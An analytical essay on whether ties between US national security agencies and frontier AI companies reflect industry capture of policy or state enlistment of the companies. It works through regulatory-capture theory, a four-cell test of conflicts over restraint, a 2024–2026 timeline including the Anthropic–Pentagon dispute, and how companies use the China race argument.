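# Industry capture of national security policy versus state enlistment of AI companies

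## The two readings and how events can test them

Since 2024 the United States government has developed close ties on national security with the companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level yet built. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies sell to the military and the intelligence agencies, and their executives advise officials on foreign rivals. The chip makers that supply them need the government's permission to sell their best chips to China.

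People who study this closeness explain it in two ways. One reading, which political scientists call capture, is that the companies steer security policy toward their own commercial interests. The other, better called enlistment, is that the government drafts the companies into its contest with rival states, above all China. Which reading is right matters most for restraint, meaning delaying, limiting or stopping the development or release of an AI system judged unsafe. Curbing the companies' influence should help if they are the obstacle to restraint, but if the government itself doesn't want restraint, it would block it even without any corporate influence.

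A signed agreement looks the same under either reading. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a $200 million Pentagon pilot program with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to contract documents reported by The Intercept (2026), engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises (games that simulate real situations), Google would lead seminars on "responsible AI", and the companies would forecast the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon hoped that these exchanges would refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

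The companies selling AI to the military are teaching it what to worry about, which fits the capture reading. The military is also getting civilian products reshaped for its own purposes, which fits the enlistment reading. Reading the contracts more closely won't show who persuaded whom.

### Capture

The modern idea of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is the least attractive because new firms will enter the industry to claim a share.

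One of Stigler's examples involves national security. When he wrote, the United States limited oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion a year or more. The official defense of the quotas was that the country needed its own petroleum in case of war, which Stigler did not take seriously. A tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply and sent the profits to the Treasury, while quotas kept the gain with existing refiners. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI policy. An analyst can identify the cheapest way to reach the stated security goal, then check whether the industry got a more expensive policy that suits it better.

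Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He described the problem of regulation as finding out when an industry can use the state and when it is "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". In the AI case, the first possibility corresponds to industry capture of national security policy and the second to state enlistment of AI companies.

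Stigler's standard of proof was loose, though. According to an essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about business and politics, he overclaimed in the article by using the words "as a rule". A more serious problem is that he proposed inferring a policy's purpose from its effects, by seeing who gained and concluding that they arranged it. Every policy makes somebody richer, so this method will always find someone who appears to have arranged it.

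The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss tried to repair this. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it has to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
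- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor the fact that the industry benefited is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that regulated the railroads would eventually come to share their views. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Similarly, a leaked strategy memo from an AI company would be good evidence of intent but would not show whether policy changed.

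They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some net good. In a third variety, corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler hardly considered this variety, but it is the one people usually have in mind with AI. Emile Ayoub, who wrote *The Business of Military AI* (2026) with Amos Toh for the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that the industry has gained a real say over security policy, and that the leading AI firms present heavy regulation as a danger to the country.

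The right remedy depends on which of the two varieties of capture is occurring. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler to AI and expects large technology firms to shape the rules that should constrain them. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the general law of contract, tort and crime. If the capture is corrosive, following that advice would give the companies the weaker regulation they wanted.

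### What changes when the policy is national security

Most studies of capture concern airlines, railroads, banks or drugs, where a rule has a text, a docket of public comments and usually a court case. Security policy leaves a much smaller public record. Officials classify the uses of a system, and often the reasons for buying it. An outsider may learn that a policy changed without learning who asked for the change. This makes the third item on Carpenter and Moss's list, already the hardest to show in any field, even harder to show here.

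Unlike an airline, which has millions of customers, an American weapons maker has essentially one, the US government. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that Lockheed Martin gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts. Such dependence gives a firm a strong reason to try to shape the government's views, but it also gives the government the power to ruin the firm. AI companies get most of their revenue from civilian business for now, which should make them somewhat harder for the government to pressure than Lockheed.

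The worst problem is establishing a baseline, since any charge of capture depends on what the public interest would have required. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the baseline from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably well for clean air, but security statutes leave a great deal to the president's discretion. The public interest in security policy also depends on how dangerous the foreign rival is, which outsiders can't check. Some of the people best placed to estimate how far Chinese AI has come work at the American companies that compete with it. When they tell officials that the gap is small, they may be lobbying, they may be right, or, quite possibly, both.

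### Enlistment

Enlistment means that a government uses contracts, permissions, ownership or compulsion to make companies serve its strategic aims. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu writes that AI companies for years presented themselves as politically neutral research labs, with governments as regulators and occasional partners, but that cooperation with the Pentagon has made this image hard to maintain.

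The fullest early statement of this reading for AI appeared in 2024 under the label "soft nationalization", meaning that the government increases its control over AI companies through many separate powers without owning the companies outright. The statement listed thirteen sets of these powers, each ranging from mild to severe.

| Area | Sets of powers | One set, from mild to severe |
|---|---|---|
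| Management | oversight; management; joint projects | one-off contracts, joint research, partnerships to build military models, a merger of the labs into a federal agency |
| Operations | limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | reports on large training runs, approval in advance, licenses, a ban |
| Security | personnel; control of research; cybersecurity; containment | security clearances, bans on working for rivals, travel limits, government employment |
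| Finance | shareholding; profits and taxes | a minority stake, a special share with a veto, a majority, a full buyout |

The central claim is that as AI comes to matter more for military power, officials will use more of their powers, and stronger forms of each, but only as much control as the security problem seems to require. In one of the proponents' scenarios, offered as an illustration and not a forecast, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China can field swarms of autonomous drones. The US government responds by requiring AI labs to put substantial resources into military work, placing government representatives on their boards, demanding clearances for key researchers and issuing permits for the most advanced chips. The labs are not nationalized, but they can no longer decide by themselves what to work on.

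The proponents were arguing against a more dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the government would gather frontier AI research into a single state project, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The proponents thought this unlikely. Officials believe that private competition gives the United States its lead, and wouldn't want to disrupt it. A takeover would also face huge legal and financial obstacles, because the firms are enormous (Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, about $3 trillion) and their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of the business. And the government can probably get what it wants for less by combining milder powers, with full ownership as a last resort.

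They also concluded that Washington won't slow frontier AI unless an international agreement binds China too, though it might curb particular capabilities that bring large risks and little advantage. In their argument, the government declines to slow down because of its own goals, and lobbyists play no part.

Soon after publication, a reader pointed out a weakness in the list. It includes contracts and inspections, but most American industries have plenty of both, and nobody says that the state has nationalized them. The proponents conceded that the label fits badly at the mild end. A government contract therefore can't by itself count as evidence of enlistment, just as a company's profit can't by itself count as evidence of capture. Enlistment needs a standard of proof like Carpenter and Moss's: a strategic aim on the government's side, a change in what the company does, and some reason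 to think that the company would otherwise have acted differently. The claim of steady tightening also needs a test it could fail. If officials repeatedly loosen a control they already hold because companies ask them to, that should count against that claim.

### A table of four cells

Both standards depend on what would have happened if the other side had wanted something different. That can't be observed directly, but sometimes the two sides do want different things, and then the outcome is informative. This method is decades old. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies power in America, recounts Robert Dahl's 1958 complaint that theorists of a ruling elite had never tested their hypothesis against an array of specific cases. Dahl's allies then expected everyone else to study who prevails in actual decisions.

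For AI the decisions that matter concern restraint, and each side can either want it or oppose it.

| | Government wants restraint | Government opposes restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Company wants restraint** | Agreement. Restraint happens. | Conflict. If restraint falls, the government prevailed. If it holds, the company did. |
| **Company opposes restraint** | Conflict. If restraint falls, the company prevailed. If it holds, the government did. | Agreement. No restraint happens. |

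An event in either of the conflict cells is a conflict case. These cases are especially important because when two parties want the same thing, obedience can't show which of them is stronger. The political science paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates this with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man halts because he is a trained soldier who thinks one should always obey sentries, he would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed. The gun made no difference, even though the sentry appeared to have power over him.

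Odds also show why disagreements between companies and agencies are better evidence than agreements. Suppose that a company and an agency both want to release a model quickly, and they do. The chance of that is close to 100% whether companies or the government run the policy, so the release shouldn't change anyone's opinion. Now suppose that the agency wanted a delay, the company didn't, and the delay was dropped. Someone might put the chance of that at 80% if capture is the true account and 20% if enlistment is (the figures are invented). Then the event favors capture by four to one, and a person who started undecided should end up 80% confident in capture.

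Bachrach and Baratz add two more cases to the sentry example. In the first, a saboteur ignores the order and the sentry shoots him. This is force, which again isn't power on their definition because the saboteur never complied, and having to use it is "an admission of defeat". In the second, a man who wants to die but can't bring himself to kill himself deliberately walks on, and the sentry shoots him. Here the victim had the power, because he used the sentry's threat to get what he wanted.

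Both have counterparts in AI policy. A company may refuse a demand and take the punishment, which is different from giving in. A company may also privately welcome an order it complains about in public, for instance because the order binds its competitors too.

### One invented case, four ways

Suppose a company called Norrland has finished a model that can help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. Outside testers think six months of work would fix this. Assume they are right, so the public interest favors waiting.

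*Both want to wait.* Norrland announces a delay for testing, and the government praises it. On the capture reading, Norrland wants the testing made compulsory because small rivals couldn't afford it, which would create the barrier to new competitors that Stigler described. On the enlistment reading, the government wanted the delay so that it could have six months of exclusive use. The event is consistent with both readings.

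If neither Norrland nor the officials want to wait, the model comes out on schedule. The announcement would read the same whether Norrland's staff had convinced officials that a Chinese lab was three months behind or the officials had wanted the model on military networks by autumn all along.

*Norrland wants to wait and the government doesn't.* Officials threaten to cancel its contracts, then to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. If Norrland releases the model, the government has shown power over it, and the enlistment reading gains considerable support. If Norrland holds out and officials let the matter drop, this would show only that the government can't command the company. It wouldn't show capture, because the public still got what it needed. If Norrland holds out and officials punish it, they may have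 lost this model but frightened every other developer into complying, so the result depends on what the other developers do next.

*The government wants to wait and Norrland doesn't.* An agency orders the six-month wait, Norrland lobbies against it, and after five weeks the agency withdraws the order. If no new safety evidence came in during those weeks, this is about as strong as evidence for capture from a single case can be, though Carpenter and Moss would want to see it happen repeatedly. If the order stands, the government has shown that it can overrule the company. That counts against capture, but less clearly in favor of enlistment, since a government may enforce a safety rule without a strategic aim.

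The two conflict cells therefore test different readings. Capture is most naturally tested when companies oppose restraint and the government favors it, and enlistment when their positions are reversed. Both readings could pass, so some theories treat them as parts of one mechanism. If they are, restraint would lose no matter which side favored it.

The table must exclude ordinary bargaining. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* draws the line well in discussing the February 2026 dispute, in which Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is normal in procurement for a seller to decline a buyer's unusual requirements and for the buyer to go elsewhere. The dispute went beyond that because the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from covered government work.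 The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the statutes behind the designation were a response to foreign threats such as the Chinese firm Huawei, and that Anthropic said it would go to court. *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, a briefing from the think tank BISI, records that OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military networks on February 28, after the government had acted against Anthropic. The dispute concerned limits on use, which are closely related to restraint as defined above but not identical to it, and the table treats it the same way.

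### What the test misses

A side that expects to lose a dispute may never start it. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like can have all of them enacted without having any power over Congress. Likewise, a company may ask only for what officials will grant, and officials may demand only what the company will accept. If so, the open conflicts are an unrepresentative sample, limited to cases where someone misjudged the other side or wanted a public fight.

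Some questions never come up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz call these nondecisions, and take an example from a study of a small American town, where school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew how the town's leaders would react. The counterpart in AI policy might be an official who never drafts a licensing rule because all their colleagues accept the China race argument, which holds that the United States must not slow or burden its AI companies because China would take the lead. No conflict appears, so the case falls in a cell of the table where the two sides agree, and the table can't test the readings there. If companies worked for years to make that argument feel obvious, the table misses the most successful kind of capture. The political theorist Steven Lukes later treated this shaping of what people want as a further dimension of power. The state can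 shape what companies want too, since a company that has hired former officers and built its plans around military customers may come to want what the Pentagon wants.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a reply to Bachrach and Baratz, objects that they fail to distinguish decisions that someone covertly prevented from decisions that the general climate made unlikely, and that their approach doesn't help empirical work. Dahl similarly complained that if the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer in hidden elites can always posit another group behind them, and then another behind that one. Carpenter and Moss sensibly accept that an industry can capture the assumptions and vocabulary of its regulators, but ask for the same proof as for other kinds of capture, including proof that firms set out to do it for their own benefit. Such efforts leave traces in dropped drafts, withdrawn proposals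 and the budgets of the people who made the argument popular, but they are much harder to score than an open quarrel.

The table's other limit is that it treats "company" and "government" as single actors, and neither is one. In Stigler's oil industry, the smallest refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. The AI industry is more divided. According to the newsletter writer mayaakim, in *Same Stance, Different Dance*, Anthropic spent over $1 million in a single quarter lobbying for stricter export controls (legal limits on selling a technology to foreigners, or giving them access to it, without a government license). When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision "crazy". Nvidia prevailed and Anthropic lost, so the decision wasn't a win or a loss for the industry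 as a whole. The companies are also divided internally. The same newsletter reports that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly over its stance on China, and believed that most employees disagreed with the company's language.

"The government" may mean the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, Congress or a court, and these often want different things. A company that beats one of them usually has help from another. Each case should therefore identify which firm wanted what, which office opposed it, and who else was on each side, instead of referring only to "industry" and "the government". Fewer cases will then clearly support one reading, but those that do will be stronger evidence.

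### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- **November 2024:** Anthropic and the data company Palantir announce that they will offer Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announce a partnership on defenses against drones.
- **June and July 2025:** The Pentagon signs AI contracts with OpenAI, then with Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia and AMD agree to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
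- **August 2025:** The US government agrees to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.
- **December 2025:** President Trump says that Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 chips to China, with a 25% cut for the government.
- **February 27, 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labels the company a supply chain risk.
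- **February 28, 2026:** OpenAI announces its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks.
- **June 2026:** The US government issues an order against two of Anthropic's Claude models.

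## How companies use the China race argument

The China race argument usually passes from companies to officials in four steps. A company points to a real Chinese program, describes it as a threat to the United States, and attaches a policy request. An official then repeats the description, sometimes while granting the request. Each step needs checking separately, because a company can describe China accurately and still ask for something that has little to do with China.

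In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's ambition to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI, and gives its target for the domestic industry as $150 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that in October 2018 President Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. It is less clear what China wants to lead in, since its later plans put more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on building the most capable system first.

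### The argument from 2017 to 2026

The fullest history of the argument is a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the journalist Liu. Liu drew on it for the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which follows the argument through testimony, advertisements, essays and letters to the government, and compares each use with what the speaker wanted at the time. This is good evidence that companies used the argument in many disputes. But the authors chose the cases, so we can't infer from them how often companies used the argument or how often it worked.

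Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a party to this debate. It also funds the center where Liu works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two research groups, CSET and RAND, that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. Liu does name people close to the funder among those who spread the race story, which is somewhat reassuring.

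One early case is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, after the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned of a strategic threat from Chinese technology companies, and argued that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind them. China had nothing to do with the scandal. The senators were worried about privacy, and Zuckerberg's answer presented stricter rules as a gift to a foreign rival. (Two years earlier he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square, which Liu describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government.)

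The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, reports in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that opponents of a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill all used the China race argument. AI Now thinks that for years companies used the argument mainly to oppose regulation, and that from about 2023 they also used it to justify direct investment, subsidies and export controls. It calls this later phase "AI arms race 2.0".

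Military suppliers had been asking for money for some time. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir also pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Liu places these facts side by side, and they suggest industry influence. But in 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper had already given China's ambitions as his reason why the technology sector should work with the military. His appeal fits the enlistment reading, in which the government recruits companies by warning them about China.

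The argument doesn't always work. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

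The case most directly about restraint is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Judged by its outcome, the case supports the capture explanation, since legislators wanted the restraint and large parts of the industry opposed it.

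It is less clear how much the China argument contributed. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom against the bill, but the sentence AI Now quotes from their letter is about "the innovation economy of California". That is an argument about local business, and a governor could find it sufficient without considering China.

A year later, a campaign against state laws generally used the same argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and let China surge ahead.

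### OpenAI's requests

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy that it published that summer. OpenAI (2025) sent fifteen pages. Transformer reports that the document mentions China more than 30 times. That is right only if the abbreviations PRC and CCP (for the People's Republic of China and the Chinese Communist Party) count as mentions, because the word "China" itself appears about three times. Liu's larger point survives the recount. OpenAI made five groups of proposals and connected each of them to the contest with China:

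- **State laws.** Companies that voluntarily cooperate with federal agencies would get relief from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047. OpenAI's reason was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- **Export controls.** The ban on selling advanced chips to China would stay, but more countries would be able to buy freely, without caps on computing power.
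- **Copyright.** The government would protect the right to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers can use such data and Americans can't, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
- **Infrastructure.** Data centers would get tax credits, loans, guaranteed government purchases and faster permits, because otherwise the world's investment would go to projects that the CCP backs.
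- **Government use.** Agencies would approve AI tools faster, pay for custom models for classified work and speed up security clearances for AI labs.

OpenAI also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers prioritize gas turbines and transformers for data centers. The request targeted OpenAI's suppliers, whereas people who write about enlistment usually treat the law as a threat to AI companies themselves.

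Stigler asked whether a cheaper policy than oil quotas would have met the same security goal, and the same question applies to OpenAI's copyright request. If OpenAI is right that Chinese labs will train on everything regardless of the law, American labs would need access to the same material, but they wouldn't need it for free. Congress could create a compulsory license, which would let labs use any work for a set fee. OpenAI's proposal would do more for competitiveness, because Chinese labs would not pay that fee. But that proposal would also leave all of the gain with the labs, much as the quotas left it with the refiners.

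The Action Plan overlapped a good deal with the letter. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the administration "incredibly accessible", so the company had the chance to persuade officials.

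But OpenAI opened its letter with a quotation from Trump's January 2025 executive order, which had already made American dominance the goal of federal AI policy. It then cited a speech by Vice President Vance, and in the infrastructure section it endorsed financing ideas that the administration had already proposed. Overlap alone doesn't show whether a company persuaded the president or wrote its requests to match his order.

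### What senators repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked more closely at how officials take up what companies tell them. The study covers the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Leach coded whole statements instead of counting words because the aim was to find broad ideas that recur across the hearings.

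Industry witnesses and senators agreed that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the service of the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last idea AI nationalism, and the China race argument is part of it. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake detection company, warned them against adopting regulations like China's. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI that reinforces Communist Party values, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

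Leach concludes that industry connected American values with unhindered development, and that senators then took up the connection. The quoted examples don't establish that order, because Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Leach also gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether senators brought up China more often after hearing from companies.

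The coding itself started from Lukes's idea of power as the shaping of what people want, and looked for framings of the public interest that industry dominates. A researcher who looks for such framings will probably find them. What the analysis does establish is that senators of the party then in the majority spoke about AI and national values in much the same terms as the companies, and that industry had more seats at the witness table than anyone else. (Leach puts its share at ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't fit the total of 21 given elsewhere in the paper.)

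### Opposite requests from one argument

Company leaders and politicians use the China race argument to support different policies, which makes it harder to see whose interests it serves. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covered a summit where Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control, but wanted American technology to spread more widely around the world. Senator Ted Cruz thought that beating China should come before regulation.

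| Who | How the United States falls behind | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Safety rules slow American labs | Reject SB 1047 |
| American Edge Project (Meta-funded) | State laws differ and pile up | Avoid a patchwork of state rules |
| OpenAI | Chinese labs use data that Americans can't | Protect training on copyrighted work, among much else |
| Nvidia | The world doesn't build on American chips | Relax export controls |
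| Anthropic | Chinese labs obtain American chips and copy American models | Tighten export controls and punish copying |

In each row, the request also suits the business of the company making it, except perhaps in OpenAI's row, which is long and covers many things. Nvidia sells chips and wants more buyers. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, so it loses nothing directly when Nvidia can't sell to those labs. AI Now calls the new arms race a "double-edged sword" because the fear of China that protected technology firms from regulation also closed a huge market to the firms that sell hardware.

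The most developed case for tighter controls is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 14, 2026. Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China is almost level and authoritarian governments help set the rules. Which one happens depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centers, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop these practices.

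Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to make rules for fear of falling behind. A large lead, in its view, gives both more time to take precautions. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic therefore agree that the United States must stay ahead, but Andreessen Horowitz thinks a testing law would lose the country its lead, while Anthropic thinks a lead makes such measures practical.

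It is a little surprising, then, that the paper doesn't ask for a testing requirement. Its three requests are to close the gaps in chip controls, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, by contrast, welcomed the plan's work on safety testing and called both strict export controls and transparency standards for developers the crucial next steps. The May 2026 paper has a detailed program for getting ahead of China but no comparable program for using the time gained.

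The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He notes that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the deadline has since moved to 2028. His more serious objection is about how fast a new capability changes the balance of power. Anthropic says a regime could put one into military use in weeks. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took far longer to spread through economies and armies, and electricity took decades. If AI is similar, a two-year window matters less, and the main drawback of the controls, that they push China to build its own chip industry, matters more.

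Ding also doubts that a bigger American lead makes anyone safer. He cites a well-known model of AI races in which extra competitors increase the risk when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is high. He adds that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

One reader objected that Ding hardly takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve very fast. I think this is a fair criticism when it comes to capabilities. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But finding bugs quickly is different from reorganizing an army, so Ding's point about organizations needs a separate answer.

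### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's opponents accuse it of capture as well. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had compared AI to a creature that people must learn to tame (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

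Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so gets rid of startups and open-source models. Such rules would be the barrier against new competitors that Stigler described. The charge concerns fear of AI itself, not fear of China.

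Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, chief executive Dario Amodei rejected what he called "inaccurate claims" in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He stressed that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's orders on AI competitiveness, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He also cited Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon agreement and its support for SB 53, a California safety law with exemptions for startups, according to a summary by AllMind. The Decoder notes that he took a hard line on China and emphasized that Anthropic doesn't do business with firms linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic thus answered the charge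 of using fear partly by showing that it shared the White House's fear of China.

Sacks's charge does poorly by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Federal policy was moving toward fewer rules, against Anthropic's wishes, and the exemptions in SB 53 are hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups. Anthropic also opposed SB 1047 at first and later gave it only hedged support, which is odd for a company that wants to use strict rules against its competitors. (AI Now cites the same history as evidence that Anthropic's commitment to regulation is weak.) None of this shows that Anthropic's motives are pure, and rules that burden every large developer might still benefit the one best prepared for them. But Sacks would need to identify a rule that does this and show that Anthropic got it passed.

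### Whether officials needed persuading

There is a good deal of evidence that American officials feared foreign AI without any help from today's companies. AI Now recounts that in the 1980s, three decades before OpenAI was founded, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of anxiety about Japan. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, traces the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security, although it also reports critics' view that the framing promotes commercial interests. Liu quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. Officials have less reason to perform in such conversations than in a speech, but by then they had also been listening to the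 companies for years.

Some officials use the argument against the wishes of the industry, including Nvidia. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who leads the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the need for a decisive lead in the AI race when explaining why China is so eager to buy American chips.

Ó hÉigeartaigh reaches the stronger conclusion that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the idea of China racing to superintelligence (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In an earlier passage, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If he is right, the argument fails at the second of its four steps,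 the description. But "US-associated actors" include officials, commissions and think tanks, so his claim could be entirely correct and still leave open whether companies persuaded the state.

Some of the people who make the argument plainly believe it, as Liu grants. Anthropic loses money by turning away customers linked to the Chinese state, which is better evidence of belief than an essay. Profit is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because a sincere believer would make the same investments as a cynic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

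A self-serving argument can still be true. A company that gains when officials fear China would describe China as frightening in either case, so its word alone should count for little, but anyone can check the evidence it cites. Anthropic's paper refers to a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and to a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. These claims are as reliable as their sources, regardless of who collected them. Independent critics also accept part of the premise. Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition and the risks are real, but that Washington's picture of a single decisive race to AGI is incomplete.

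Testimony, advertisements and policy letters are good evidence that companies used the argument, what they wanted when they did, and which officials spoke in similar terms, but they can't show that the argument changed a decision. Companies that invoke China don't always get their way. Anthropic and Nvidia did not both get what they wanted on chips, although Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Biden's officials restricted chip sales in order to beat China, and Trump's officials loosened the restrictions for the same reason, so something other than the argument must explain the reversal.

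The China race argument may have more influence over which proposals people make. All five requests in the table above assume that the United States must stay ahead, and none asks American developers to slow down. An official who wanted a mandatory delay for unsafe models would have to answer all of them.

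## Money, personnel and expertise as channels of influence

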